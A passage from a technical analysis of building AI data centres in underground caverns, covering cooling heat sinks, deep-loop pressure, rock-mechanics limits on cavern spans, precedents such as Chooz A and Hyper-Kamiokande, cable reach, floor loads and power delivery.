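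The sea has no such limit, and a cavern in a rocky coast would have the most dependable heat sink. A flow of 24 cubic metres a second is ordinary for a coastal power station, since a large nuclear reactor discards about 2,000 MW of waste heat, twice as much as the largest reference case. Seawater corrodes ordinary steel and carries mussels and weed into the pipes, so operators would keep it in a separate circuit with corrosion-resistant heat exchangers, which is well-understood engineering.

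Little water flows through a lake, so it warms until its surface loses the added heat to the air as fast as the cluster supplies it. As a rough rule, each square metre of surface loses an extra 40 W for every degree that the lake is above its natural temperature. If the lake warmed by 10 K, a 1,000 MW cluster would need about 2.5 square kilometres of well-mixed water, far less than the area of a large lake, and a 50 MW cluster would need about an eighth of a square kilometre.

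Electronics Online's *Underground cooling for AI data centres* describes how a data centre can pump groundwater from an aquifer, a layer of porous rock or sediment full of water, pass it through a heat exchanger and return it warm. If the water warms by 20 K, removing 1,000 MW of heat would take 12 cubic metres of water a second. A very productive well yields perhaps 100 litres a second, so the site would need around 120 wells to extract the water and another 120 to return it. A 50 MW site would need six of each.

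The heat then stays in the ground. Winick and colleagues' figures for saturated rock with 20% porosity imply that an aquifer 50 m thick could absorb 1,000 MW for 100 days under about 3 square kilometres of land, again with a 20 K rise. This is far better than solid granite, because water carries the heat through the pores. But deep groundwater can move very slowly. Waters and colleagues report speeds of 5 to 15 metres a year in the strata near Krasnoyarsk. Over a year of continuous use, the warmed area would exceed 10 square kilometres, and the next run would need more. An aquifer is therefore a plausible heat sink for one run or a small site, but a poor one for a permanent gigawatt load. The site would also need strong rock for the caverns close to porous rock for the water.

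Where there is no suitable body of water, the heat has to go into the air. An evaporative cooling tower sprays warm water into an air stream, and each kilogram that evaporates removes about 2.4 MJ of heat. If evaporation carries all the heat, the 1,000 MW case uses about 36,000 cubic metres of water a day, the 200 MW case 7,200 and the 50 MW case 1,800. The tower needs somewhat more than this because the remaining water becomes salty and some of it has to be replaced. A tower could in principle stand in a cavern, but it makes much more sense to build it in the open because the largest case would need roughly 10,000 cubic metres of outside air a second.

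Dry coolers, like the 175 that Computer Weekly reported at Lake Mariner, use almost no water, but they need the enormous air flow that rules out air cooling underground. A cavern site that relies on dry coolers therefore has a field of them above ground, where they can draw air without tunnels, and pipes connect them to the computers below.

### Pumping power and the pressure of a deep loop

Pumping takes little power if the water circulates in a closed loop. The weight of the water in the descending pipe balances the weight in the rising one, so the pumps have to overcome only friction. With smooth pipes 3.2 m across, a sink 5 km from the caverns and a flow of 24 cubic metres a second, overcoming friction takes as much energy as lifting the water about 17 m. Pumps that are 80% efficient would use about 5 MW to do this. Heat exchangers and the pipes within the halls would add a similar amount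 or somewhat more, bringing the total to only 1 or 2% of the cluster's power.

An open circuit can need much more pumping power. If river water runs down to a cavern 300 m below the river and loses its pressure there, it has to be pumped back up. Lifting 24 cubic metres a second that far takes 70 MW, or 88 MW with realistic pumps. A turbine on the way down could recover part of this. A cavern inside a hill, level with the river, needs almost no lifting and is probably the better choice for anyone who can choose the site.

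The difficulty with the closed loop is pressure, which rises by about one bar for every 10 m of depth. At the Chooz A nuclear plant in France, emergency water tanks stood about 200 m above the reactor, and an engineer quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Excavating Chooz A* says they supplied water at 20 bar by gravity alone. Even with the pumps off, the pressure at the bottom of a closed loop would be 29 bar at a depth of 300 m and nearly 100 bar at 1,000 m.

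Liquid-cooled racks don't tolerate the deep loop's pressure of 29 bar. The loop would have to end near the caverns in heat exchangers that can withstand it, and a second, low-pressure loop would carry heat from the racks to them. The main pipes are conventional. At 29 bar, a steel pipe 3.2 m across needs a wall about 3 cm thick, and hydroelectric plants carry larger flows at higher pressures. But 10 km of such pipe holds about 80,000 cubic metres of water. A break near the bottom could drain much of it into the caverns, so the loop would need valves that close automatically and a safe place for leaked water to go.

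If the pumps stop, the operator can cut power to the computers, and they will stop producing heat almost immediately. Reactor fuel, by comparison, keeps producing heat after shutdown. The operator of a cluster therefore needs only enough cool water to absorb the heat released during an orderly stop. At 1,000 MW, that takes about 1,400 cubic metres per minute if the water warms by 10 K.

### Why warm coolant helps

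Heat flows only from a warmer place to a cooler one, so each exchanger between the racks and the outside air needs a temperature difference of a few degrees. A dry cooler might deliver water 8 K warmer than the outside air. The exchanger at the bottom of the deep loop might add 3 K, and the one beside the racks another 3 K. With these fairly typical values, the coolant reaches the racks 14 K warmer than the outside air, compared with 11 K at a surface site, which doesn't need the deep exchanger.

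Racks that accept coolant at 45 °C can then run on dry coolers alone until the air reaches about 31 °C. Racks that need 25 °C coolant would require chillers (refrigeration machines) whenever the air was warmer than 11 °C. Chillers can release heat at a higher temperature, but they use a lot of electricity, all of which also turns into heat. Warm-water cooling therefore makes up for the few degrees lost across an underground site's extra heat exchanger.

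Very hot days remain a problem for dry coolers. Even in Krasnoyarsk, where January averages −18 °C, the temperature has reached 40 °C in July. If river or sea water at 25 °C cooled the racks through two heat exchangers, the coolant would reach them at about 31 °C, so a site with plenty of water should never need chillers for racks of this kind.

Warm coolant still requires a larger flow. Lowering the temperature at which coolant enters the racks from 45 °C to 30 °C lets it gain 25 K rather than 10 K, which cuts the flow needed for 1,000 MW from 24 to less than 10 cubic metres a second. Operators with a cold river could therefore save on pipes and pumps, while those with dry coolers would have to accept the larger flow on warm days.

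### Cold storage underground

American researchers are studying cold underground thermal energy storage, a way to use rock for cooling that at first seems to contradict the calculation for cavern walls. The U.S. Department of Energy describes it as injecting cold water below ground, storing it there and drawing it back up during the hours of greatest cooling demand, and compares the process to charging and discharging a battery.

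Winick and colleagues describe two versions of underground thermal storage. One moves water directly through deep, porous rock that typically holds salty water. The other circulates fluid through closed pipes in boreholes and relies on conduction into the surrounding ground, so it works in rock that water can't flow through. In both, the rock provides most of the storage capacity, and the fluid mainly carries heat in and out. At 20% porosity, the rock holds about two and a half times as much heat as the water in its pores.

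Winick and colleagues give the example of a data centre in Texas with a cooling load of 100 MW. In spring, when the air is at 20 °C, a chiller uses 20 MW of electricity to meet that load. On an August evening at 38 °C, it uses 50 MW. The operator can therefore run the chillers and dry coolers harder in spring to cool a mass of rock, then switch both off during the worst hours of summer. Winick and colleagues acknowledge that this may not minimise total annual electricity use, as the benefit comes mainly from using electricity when it is cheap.

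*Project Phase 1 Report* (2026), a later study from several US laboratories and universities, applies the idea to a cluster of the largest size. It assumes 1,000 MW of computing and auxiliary load in Arizona and Virginia, with dry coolers that consume no water. Cooling takes as little as 10 MW of electricity in cold weather and as much as 300 MW in hot summer hours, when the chillers also have to run. The grid connection would therefore have to supply at least 1,300 MW, compared with 1,000 MW including cooling in the reference case. The 300 MW is probably too high for racks that can be cooled with water at 45 °C, since they would need chillers less often.

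The storage capacities in the study range from 4 GWh of heat to more than 1,000 GWh. The smallest store could absorb 1,000 MW for four hours, and one of 1,000 GWh could do so for about six weeks. After that, the rock is too warm to provide more cooling. To use the store again, the operator has to remove the same heat and release it through the dry coolers, along with the extra heat that the chillers produce. A 100-day run would need 2,400 GWh of storage to finish without any other cooling, and the operator would have to cool the rock first. Storage therefore lets the surface coolers release heat in January instead of August, or at night instead of in the afternoon. It may also reduce how many chillers the site needs, but the site still needs a final heat sink.

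The savings could still be considerable. In *Computing Facilities Can Save Big and Keep Cool by Looking Underground* (2026), the National Laboratory of the Rockies describes computer models of 12 data centres. In the Virginia case, storage cut the cost of cooling electricity by 70%, or about $20 million a year for a 1 GW site. The laboratory is now starting a three-year project to develop demonstration sites of commercial size. An earlier modelling paper, *Techno-economic performance of reservoir thermal energy storage for data center cooling system*, found a 78% saving in cooling electricity over 20 years, but for a load of only 5 MW, a tenth of the smallest reference case. The physics is the same at every size, but a gigawatt site would need many more wells.

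### The reactors at Krasnoyarsk-26

For decades, the Soviet Union removed heat from inside a mountain at a rate comparable to that of the largest reference case. Krasnoyarsk-26, now the town of Zheleznogorsk, was a secret complex on the Yenisei that made plutonium for nuclear weapons. Waters and colleagues write that its three reactors and reprocessing plant lay in tunnels 250 to 300 m below the surface. The reactors started up between the late 1950s and 1964.

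*Making the Russian Bomb* (Cochran, Norris and Bukharin, 1995) assumes a thermal power of 2,000 MW for the last of the three reactors to estimate its plutonium production. It also assumes that the reactor ran at 80% of capacity on average, which gives 1,600 MW of heat averaged over the year. Neither number is a published measurement, but the real power would have to be less than half of the assumed 2,000 MW to fall below 1,000 MW. The reactor ran from December 1963 to April 2010 and supplied heat and electricity as well as plutonium, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia starts decommissioning plutonium-producing reactor*.

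Water from the Yenisei cooled the first two reactors, flowing through the core and back into the river and carrying radioactive material with it. The third had a closed primary loop, although river water still cooled its control rods directly. Its power station was inside the mountain too. Nuclear Engineering International's *Historic ADE-2 reactor transformation underway* quotes the site's production director describing the dismantling of an underground power plant with its pipelines, steam generators and heat exchangers. Workers had to remove more than 700 tonnes of metal in one year.

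The hills beside the river probably made cooling easier. Waters and colleagues put the local ridge at 370 to 420 m above sea level and the nearby plain at 124 to 185 m. A reactor 250 to 300 m beneath the ridge top would be roughly level with the plain, so the pumps wouldn't have had to lift river water very far.

A reactor can use less water than a cluster of the same power, however, because it can heat the water much more. Removing 2,000 MW takes 48 cubic metres of water a second if the water warms by 10 K, but only about 7 if it warms by 70 K. Water from the Yenisei would still be below boiling point after warming by 70 K, but electronics can't run that hot. A cluster also produces its heat in thousands of racks spread over many halls, while a reactor produces it in one core, so the cluster needs far more small pipes, valves and pumps to carry the heat to the main pipes. Krasnoyarsk-26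 is strong evidence that a river can cool a gigawatt inside a mountain, but weaker evidence about the plumbing in the halls.

The same complex also shows a risk of using rock as a heat sink. Between 1972 and 1993, its operators injected several thousand cubic metres of acidic radioactive waste into a deep layer of sand through two wells. Cochran and colleagues report that the formation around the waste heated to 180 °C, with a design limit of 230 to 240 °C after 20 to 25 years. Radioactive decay kept supplying heat, and the ground could lose it only slowly. These layers also could not practically have accepted a cluster's cooling water. The wells for another kind of waste each took 40 to 350 cubic metres a day. At a 20 K rise, 1,000 MW needs about a million cubic metres of water a day, which would require nearly 3,000 wells at the higher rate.

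### Chooz A

French and Belgian power companies built Chooz A, a smaller version of the same idea, inside a hill in the Ardennes. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the reactor and its auxiliary equipment were in separate caverns 200 m below the hilltop and 60 m from the hillside. The plant generated electricity from 1967 to 1991. Global Energy Monitor's *Chooz nuclear power plant* lists its thermal capacity as 1,040 MW, almost exactly the largest reference size, and its net electrical output as 305 MW.

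All 1,040 MW of heat had to leave the reactor cavern. Four steam generators took heat from the reactor's water, and the steam carried it to the turbines. About 735 MW then remained as waste heat, and removing it would take about 18 cubic metres of river water a second at a 10 K rise. The plant produced 38 TWh of electricity over 24 years, so its average thermal output was probably around 600 MW. This average is three times the middle reference size.

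The comparison with the reactors is rather generous to a computer cluster, because steam carries far more heat per kilogram than warm coolant. A kilogram of steam gives up around 2 MJ when it condenses, while a kilogram of coolant warmed by 10 K carries about 42 kJ, so a cluster would have to pump nearly 50 times as much mass to move the same heat. Water is much denser than steam, so the pipes don't grow in proportion, and 3.2 m pipes are quite possible in a tunnel only 60 m long. Both reactor sites also had caverns close to a hillside and a river nearby, which a deep mine on a dry plateau would lack.

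### Refrigeration in deep gold mines

South Africa's deepest gold mines extend nearly 4 km below ground, where the rock can be hotter than 60 °C, and they need large refrigeration plants so that people can work there. Much of the heat comes from the rock and from air that warms as its own weight compresses it on the way down. A big mine typically has tens of megawatts of cooling capacity, which is comparable with the 50 MW reference case and far below 1,000 MW.

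These mines are a useful precedent for moving heat over a great vertical distance. Supplying 50 MW of cooling with water that warms by 20 K takes about 0.6 cubic metres of water a second. If the water leaves the pipes underground, as it does when a mine uses it for spraying and drilling, pumps have to lift it back to the surface. Lifting it 3 km takes at least 18 MW, more than a third of the cooling the water provides. Some mines send down ice instead. A kilogram of ice that melts and then warms to 20 °C absorbs about five times as much heat as a kilogram of water that warms by 20 K, so the pumps have to lift only about a fifth as much water.

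Removing 1,000 MW of heat from a depth of 3 km with an open water circuit would take at least 350 MW of pumping power if the water warmed by 20 K. A closed loop would avoid nearly all of that pumping, but the pressure at the bottom would be close to 300 bar. A large cluster does not need to be that deep, and at 200 or 300 m both the pressure and the rock temperature are much easier to manage.

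## Cavern spans, floor area and floor loading

A cluster as powerful as the reactors at Krasnoyarsk-26 and Chooz needs far more floor space than they did, probably well over 100,000 square metres if its halls resemble those of surface data centres. The number of caverns needed depends mainly on how wide a roof the rock can support.

### What limits the width of a roof

Rock deep underground carries the weight of all the rock above it. When builders excavate an opening, that load shifts to the surrounding rock, much as the weight above a masonry arch passes to the sides. Unbroken rock could span a very wide hall in this way, but nearly all rock contains joints, natural cracks that divide it into blocks. In hard rock, the usual danger is that a block slides or drops out of the roof and loosens its neighbours. A wider roof cuts across more joints and exposes bigger wedges of rock between them.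 A wedge of the same shape but twice the width is also twice as high, so the supports must hold twice the weight per square metre of roof.

Horizontal stress helps support the roof up to a point, because it squeezes the blocks of rock together. Near the surface there may be too little of it, while at depth there may be so much that slabs of sound rock break off, which engineers call spalling. According to the Norwegian Geotechnical Institute's handbook *Using the Q-system* (2025), spalling can begin when the largest stress in the rock approaches a fifth of the rock's compressive strength. In granite with a strength of 150 MPa, that is 30 MPa, which the weight of the overlying rock alone would produce at a depth of about 1,100 m. At 200 to 300 m the vertical stress is only 5 to 8 MPa, although the horizontal stress can be considerably higher.

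Water also weakens a roof. Its pressure pushes the faces of a joint apart, which reduces the friction between them, and flowing water can soften or wash out the minerals that fill the joint.

### The Q-system

Engineers often sum up these conditions in one number, Q. Nick Barton, Reidar Lien and Johnny Lunde of NGI published the method in 1974, and the institute later revised it using nearly 2,000 further records from underground excavations. The formula has six inputs:

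Q = (RQD / Jn) × (Jr / Ja) × (Jw / SRF)

| Input | What it describes | Best value | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|
| RQD, rock quality designation | Percentage of a drill core in unbroken pieces longer than 10 cm | 100 | 10 |
| Jn, joint set number | How many sets of parallel joints cross the rock | 0.5 (massive rock) | 20 (crushed rock) |
| Jr, joint roughness number | How rough and wavy the joint surfaces are | 4 | 0.5 |
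| Ja, joint alteration number | Weathering of the joints and clay inside them | 0.75 | 24 |
| Jw, joint water reduction factor | Water inflow and pressure | 1 (dry) | 0.05 |
| SRF, stress reduction factor | Too little or too much stress | 0.5 | 400 |

RQD/Jn is a rough measure of block size, Jr/Ja of the friction between blocks, and Jw/SRF of the effect of water and stress. Q runs from 0.001 to 1,000. Engineers call rock "fair" if its Q is between 4 and 10. "Very good" originally meant 40 to 100, and higher values had their own classes, but NGI's *Change log Q-handbook revision 2025* (2025) merges those classes into "very good".

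Rocscience's *Rock Mass Classification*, a textbook chapter from a maker of geotechnical software, gives the example of a 15 m wide rock-crusher chamber 2,100 m down in a mine. Two sets of rough, clean joints cross the rock, so RQD is 90, Jn is 4, Jr is 3, and both Ja and Jw are 1. SRF is about 15 at that depth, which makes Q 4.5, rated as fair rock. At 300 m the same rock would be under moderate stress, with an SRF of 1 and a Q of 67.5, rated as very good. For massive rock under stress as high as at 2,100 m, NGI's current table gives an SRF of at least 50, which would lower Q to 1.4 or less.

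### How wide a bare roof can be

The widest roof that should stand without any support follows from Q:

maximum unsupported span in metres = 2 × ESR × Q^0.4

Rocscience traces this rule to a 1980 paper by Barton and colleagues, not to the original paper. ESR, the excavation support ratio, expresses how much risk the users will accept. NGI gives values of 3 to 5 for temporary mine openings, 1.0 for powerhouses and storage rooms, and 0.8 for factories and public halls. A data centre, with expensive equipment and a permanent staff, belongs between 0.8 and 1.0.

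| Rock | Q | Bare span at ESR 1.0 | Bare span at ESR 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, lower end | 4 | 3.5 m | 2.8 m |
| Fair, upper end | 10 | 5.0 m | 4.0 m |
| Very good | 40 | 8.7 m | 7.0 m |
| Very good | 100 | 12.6 m | 10.1 m |

These spans are wide enough for corridors but too narrow for data halls. Because the exponent is only 0.4, doubling the span takes rock with a Q nearly six times as high. An unsupported roof 25 m wide would need a Q of about 550, which hardly any site has. Water can also reduce the permissible span, by more than two-thirds if Jw falls from 1 to its worst value of 0.05.

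### Bolts, sprayed concrete and anchors

Builders almost never leave a wide roof unsupported. They fix steel bolts a few metres long into the rock, which tie the loose blocks to each other and to the firmer rock above. Sprayed concrete, often reinforced with steel fibres, holds the smaller pieces between the bolts. For the crusher chamber, Rocscience arrives at bolts 2.3 m apart and 4 to 5 cm of sprayed concrete. At the ESR of 1.6 that it uses for a permanent mine opening, the roof could span only 5.8 m without support. This fairly light support allows a span more than two and a half times as wide.

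The widest caverns also need cable anchors, bundles of steel wire that crews fix deep in the rock and pull tight. The Hyper-Kamiokande cavern in Japan, built for a neutrino detector, is an extreme example. It is a cylinder 69 m across with a domed roof, under about 600 m of rock. *Excavation of a 69-m diameter and 94-m high cavern for the Hyper-Kamiokande* (Asaoka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) reports that the builders installed 579 anchors in the dome and 1,520 in the wall, some of them 22 m long, and covered the surface with 30 cm of sprayed concrete.

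Those anchors pin the loosened layer to the sound rock behind it, which carries the main load as an arch. Their initial tension adds at most 50 kPa of pressure at the rock surface, less than 1% of the smallest natural stress in the rock, and in the engineers' models it had no significant effect on loosening. Asaoka and colleagues made the dome 21 m high instead of the planned 14 m because, in the worst stress conditions they considered likely enough to design for, the flatter dome could have loosened rock to a depth of about 20 m. An anchor needs about 4 m of sound rock to hold on to, so even the longest would have been too short.

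The rock was also worse than expected. It was half as stiff as an early version of the model assumed, anchors along one weak layer carried too much load, and in September 2024 the builders found cracks in the sprayed concrete on the wall. They paused digging and installed more anchors. ICRR, the University of Tokyo institute behind the detector, describes the rock as one of the most robust in Japan. If a cavern in such good rock needed repeated redesign during construction, builders elsewhere should expect the same for any cavern near this size.

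NGI recommends computer modelling in addition to the Q method for large caverns, since Q is a guide based on past projects, mostly in hard, jointed rock. Its recommendations tend to be cautious because most of those projects didn't fail. The collapses that NGI examined generally involved a weak zone that had been overlooked or poorly mapped.

### The widest caverns so far

Asaoka and colleagues also compare the dimensions of large caverns around the world, leaving out mines and military sites.

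| Cavern | Width | Height | Length | Rock above | Rock type | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Kamiokande, Japan | 69 m | 94 m | Round | 600 m | Gneiss | Neutrino detector |
| Gjøvik, Norway | 61 m | 25 m | 91 m | 25–50 m | Gneiss | Ice hockey hall |
| Baihetan, China | 34 m | 89 m | 438 m | 260–330 m | Basalt | Hydroelectric powerhouse |
| Namikata, Japan | 26 m | 30 m | 430–485 m | 150 m | Granite | Liquefied gas storage |
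| DUNE, South Dakota, two halls | 19.8 m | 28 m | 144.5 m | 1,500 m | Schist | Neutrino detector |
| DUNE, third hall | 19.3 m | 11 m | 190 m | 1,500 m | Schist | Supporting equipment |

The Gjøvik hall opened for the 1994 Winter Olympics. Multiconsult's *Gjøvik Olympic Hall* lists its capacity as 5,300 spectators. The rock has an average Q of about 12, so at an ESR of 0.8 the widest unsupported span would be 4.3 m. The supported roof spans 61 m, about 14 times as much. This span also exceeds the thickness of the rock above it, and NGI usually lowers Q sharply in such cases. Strong horizontal pressure in the hillside probably helps hold the roof together. Gjøvik therefore shows that a 61 m span is possible, but not that it is possible under any hill of decent gneiss.

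Baihetan and Namikata are better guides for a data centre, which needs length more than extreme width. Each of Baihetan's two powerhouses holds eight 1,000 MW generating units, so people work among very large machines under a roof spanning 34 m. Namikata's halls are almost exactly the 25 m width assumed below and at least 130 m longer than the assumed 300 m. Namikata stores gas and nobody works inside it, so it is weaker evidence for the lighting, stairs and dry ceilings that a data hall needs. The DUNE halls are narrower and much shorter, but they are 1,500 m underground, far deeper than a data centre would have to be.

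### A layout of eleven caverns

Lake Mariner, a surface site, has about 161 square metres of floor area per megawatt of stated capacity. At that ratio, a 1,000 MW cluster needs 161,000 square metres. A two-storey cavern 25 m wide and 300 m long provides 15,000 square metres, so eleven caverns are enough. With pillars 30 m wide between them, the group is 575 m across and 300 m long.

| Facility power | 1,000 MW | 200 MW | 50 MW |
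|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area, if Lake Mariner's buildings serve 750 MW | 161,000 m² | 32,000 m² | 8,000 m² |
| Two-storey caverns of 25 by 300 m | 11 | 3 | 1, about half full |
| Width of the group | 575 m | 135 m | 25 m |
| Floor area, if they serve only 250 MW | 480,000 m² | 96,000 m² | 24,000 m² |
| Two-storey caverns of 25 by 300 m | 32 | 7 | 2 |
| Width of the group | 1,730 m | 355 m | 80 m |

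The lower half of the table accounts for uncertainty about what Lake Mariner's floor space serves. A smaller uncertainty is the campus's floor area, which Computer Weekly gives as both 1.3 and 1.2 million square feet. Using the lower figure would reduce the estimate from eleven caverns to ten. The estimate also treats the full 25 m span as usable, and leaving a metre along each wall for drainage and inspection would raise the count to twelve. It does not include space for the coolers, large transformers and generators that stand outdoors at Lake Mariner.

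The 50 MW case fits in a single hall about 160 m long, which is smaller than the Baihetan powerhouse in every dimension. For 200 MW, two caverns of 322 m would work as well as three of 300 m. Builders have already done everything these two cases require. The 1,000 MW case needs eleven caverns of ordinary size, far more than any entry in the comparison has together. DUNE has three.

Adding caverns is easier than widening one, if there is enough good rock. Four weak layers were critical to the stability of Hyper-Kamiokande, which is only 69 m across. A block of rock 575 m wide will probably contain several more, and some may be faults that the caverns have to avoid. Builders can avoid a fault by shifting or shortening a hall. They can also turn the whole group so that its long walls cross the main joints at a wide angle, since joints parallel to a hall tend to release long wedges from the roof.

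### How thick the pillars must be

A pillar carries the rock directly above it and roughly half of the rock above the cavern on each side. With caverns 25 m wide and pillars 30 m wide, the average vertical stress in a pillar rises to 55/30, or about 1.8 times, its natural level. At a depth of 300 m that is about 14.5 MPa. The true figure should be somewhat lower because part of the load arches over the whole group of caverns.

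The rock properties that Asaoka and colleagues used imply that a pillar without sideways support could bear very roughly 49 MPa in the best class of gneiss at the site, 20 MPa in the next class and 6 MPa in a more fractured one. At a depth of 300 m, pillars 30 m thick would therefore have a comfortable margin in the best rock and a thin one in the next class. In the fractured gneiss they would fail unless they were much thicker or the caverns much shallower.

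Pillars can be much thinner near the surface, where the load is small. Chin (2023) describes the design of two shallow caverns in Hong Kong, each about 25.8 m wide and 30.2 m high, with only 11 m of rock between them. Eleven data halls with 11 m pillars would be 385 m across instead of 575 m, but at a depth of 300 m those pillars would carry about 26 MPa, which only the best of the three classes could bear. For hard rock, 30 m is a sensible first guess, and the final width would have to come from tests at the site.

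### Denser racks and taller halls

Replacing 132 kW racks with 1 MW racks of the same footprint would free about 3,500 square metres under the racks themselves, less than a quarter of one cavern. The aisles and network cabinets would also need less space. If the computer halls make up half of the floor and shrink in proportion to the number of racks, the total would fall to about 91,000 square metres and fit in seven caverns instead of eleven. Electrical rooms, pumps and heat exchangers would fill most of that space.

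Building upwards would save more. Four storeys would fit under a roof about as high as Namikata's, and six such caverns would hold the whole cluster in a group 300 m across. But the walls would need more support. NGI normally bases roof support on the span, but uses the wall height if that is greater. The builders of Hyper-Kamiokande used about one anchor per 9 square metres of dome and one per 10 square metres of wall, so a high wall can need almost as much support per square metre as the roof. Tall pillars are also weaker than short ones of the same width. Two storeys is the cautious choice, but a builder with very good rock could probably go higher.

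### Cable lengths within the site

Copper links inside a rack work the same in a cavern as anywhere else. Between racks, Teague and colleagues give copper a reach of 3 m, which only requires neighbouring racks to stand side by side. The next level of links is optical, and its 50 m limit does affect how operators arrange the hall.

Suppose the switches are in the middle of a two-storey cavern. If a cable uses 12.5 m to reach the side wall and 10 m to reach the ceiling trays and the other floor, about 27 m remain to run along the hall in either direction. That covers 55 m of cavern, or 2,750 square metres across both floors. At Lake Mariner's average of about 26 square metres per compute rack, that area would hold about 107 racks with 7,700 accelerators. The published design for 8,192 accelerators is only slightly larger, so a group of about that size fits within 50 m of cable. Moving the electrical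 rooms to the ends of the hall would bring many more racks within reach of the switches.

Links between caverns need a different type of optical cable and transceiver. Common versions reach 500 m, 2 km or 10 km. If a cross-tunnel joins the eleven caverns at their midpoints, a central switch room is about 440 m from the farthest rack, just within the 500 m limit. The longest route between opposite corners of the site is about 875 m. Light takes a little over 4 microseconds to cover that distance in glass fibre, a tiny part of a training step that lasts seconds. Equipment with a 2 km range would cover even the group of 32 caverns.

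Caverns are long and narrow, so they need more cable than the squarer halls TeraWulf now builds. Extra cross-tunnels would shorten the routes, but every junction weakens the rock around it. The Q-system triples the joint set number, Jn, at an intersection, which divides Q by three and reduces the maximum unsupported span by 36%. Operators would probably prefer longer fibres to many more junctions.

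### The load on the floor

A full rack puts 1.5 tonnes on 0.64 square metres, about 2,300 kg per square metre or 23 kPa. Designers of ordinary data halls commonly allow 7 to 12 kPa, but that is an average over the whole floor, including aisles that carry very little. If each rack shares its load with 1.2 m of aisle, the average falls to 11 kPa, which a strong modern floor can take and an older one may not. Raised floors made of loose panels have a further problem, because each castor carries nearly 400 kg as workers roll a rack into place.

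None of this matters on the floor of a cavern. A layer of rock 85 cm thick exerts the same 23 kPa, and the rock excavated to make a hall 20 m high pressed on the floor with about 540 kPa. Sound rock can carry several thousand kPa. A thin concrete slab on a drainage layer would spread the weight and provide a level surface, even for racks two or three times as heavy. Rock that contains swelling clay or anhydrite is an exception, because it can absorb moisture and push the slab up.

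An upper storey has no rock beneath it, so it needs a frame of steel or concrete. If its columns stand 9 m apart in both directions and the floor is rated for 12 kPa, each column has to carry about 100 tonnes of equipment and nearly as much again in concrete. Floors like this are conventional in factories. The frame should stand clear of the cavern walls, which can keep moving slightly after excavation.

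The operator can avoid much of this load by putting the heavy equipment on the ground floor. At 1,000 MW, 6,300 compute racks and the aisles in front of them need less than 9,000 square metres, while the ground floors of eleven caverns total 82,500 square metres. All the racks, batteries and coolant units might well fit there, leaving the floor above for offices, spare parts and lighter network equipment. The 50 m cable limit would then determine how closely the racks had to stand, and floor strength would hardly restrict the design.

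### Getting racks and transformers inside

A crated rack on a lorry stands about 4 m high, so it fits through a road tunnel with 5 m of headroom. A goods lift can take the rack to an upper storey. A cavern in a hillside may need only a level tunnel, but reaching a depth of 300 m from flat ground takes a 3 km ramp at a 10% gradient.

Large transformers are much harder to move. One that handles several hundred megawatts can weigh 200 to 400 tonnes, and it travels on a long trailer with dozens of axles that needs wide bends and gentle slopes. At a 6% gradient, the ramp to a depth of 300 m would be 5 km long. Builders of underground hydroelectric stations already bring in turbine parts, and often transformers of similar weight, through access tunnels that are typically at least 8 m wide and high. An operator who keeps the largest transformers on the surface can use a much smaller tunnel.

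A shaft is more restrictive. DUNE's caverns are part of a former gold mine in South Dakota, and everything in them came down a shaft in pieces small enough for the hoist. A complete AI rack weighs little by mining standards, but at almost 2.5 m it may be too tall for the cage. Workers could send the cabinet and its 27 compute and switch trays down separately, but they would then have to assemble and test each of the 6,300 racks underground, including the delicate copper connections at the back.

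### Low ceilings in reused mines

In a mine with square pillars 12 m wide and passages of the same width between them, three quarters of the area is open. A single-storey 1,000 MW cluster would then occupy about 21 hectares of mine, which is large but not exceptional for a limestone or salt mine.

Ceiling height is often the bigger difficulty. A rack nearly 2.5 m tall needs at least another 1.5 m above it for coolant pipes, power rails, cable trays and lights, so about 4 m is the lowest practical height. Many limestone mines are taller than this, but most coal seams are far too thin. Few ceilings are high enough for a second storey. Workers can cut the floor deeper, but that makes the pillars taller and therefore weaker.

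Miners also work under roofs that wouldn't be acceptable in a data centre. At the ESR values of 3 to 5 for temporary openings, rock with a Q of 10 can span 15 to 25 m without support. For a permanent hall with an ESR of 1.0, the limit in the same rock is 5 m. Even a mine that has stood safely for decades may therefore need thousands of bolts and a layer of sprayed concrete before anyone installs racks.

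## Bringing the power in

The largest cluster needs 1,000 MW delivered to its halls, whether they are new caverns or an old mine. The supply normally starts at a grid substation on the surface, and getting power to that substation can be the slowest part. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *From Grid to Chip*, estimate that the grid work takes 5 to 10 years, against 18 to 36 months to build a data centre. They also report that average lead times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. A surface cluster faces the same delays. Building underground adds work only over the last few kilometres, from the substation to the racks.

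### Current and voltage

Grids deliver large amounts of power as three-phase alternating current, which needs three conductors. Each carries

current = power / (√3 × voltage)

| Facility power | 1,000 MW | 200 MW | 50 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current at 400 kV | 1,440 A | 290 A | 72 A |
| Current at 132 kV | 4,370 A | 875 A | 220 A |
| Current at 33 kV | 17,500 A | 3,500 A | 875 A |
| 33 kV circuits, at 800 A each | 22 | 5 | 2 |

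At 400 kV, a single circuit of three very thick cables can carry the whole 1,000 MW. At 33 kV, the same power takes 22 circuits, or 66 cables, if each cable carries about 800 A.

The conductors also get warm, and the heat rises with the square of the current. A copper conductor of 2,500 square millimetres has a resistance of about 0.01 ohm per kilometre when hot, so 1,440 A produces 21 W per metre in each 400 kV cable and 62 W per metre across all three. The 66 cables at 33 kV would together produce about 1,500 W per metre. Over a 5 km tunnel, the losses would be 0.3 MW at 400 kV and nearly 8 MW at 33 kV.

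Both losses are small next to 1,000 MW, but a tunnel traps the heat. Granite around a tunnel 5 m across could absorb 62 W per metre for ten years while the wall warmed by only about 8 K, making this one of the few heat loads on the site that the rock could absorb well enough. At 1,500 W per metre, the same calculation gives a rise of nearly 200 K, so a tunnel full of 33 kV cables would need strong ventilation or water pipes beside them. The plastic insulation of modern cables tolerates about 90 °C in continuous use, and the warmer the tunnel air, the less current the cables can safely carry.

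High voltage therefore has to reach a point within a few hundred metres of the halls. If the substation stood directly above a cavern 300 m down, 33 kV cables in a shaft would lose a tolerable half a megawatt or so, but the 66 cables would take up a lot of space in the shaft. 400 kV is the only sensible choice for a 5 km tunnel. The smaller sites are easier to supply. One 132 kV circuit is enough for 200 MW, and two 33 kV circuits are enough for 50 MW.

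### Cables and gas-insulated lines

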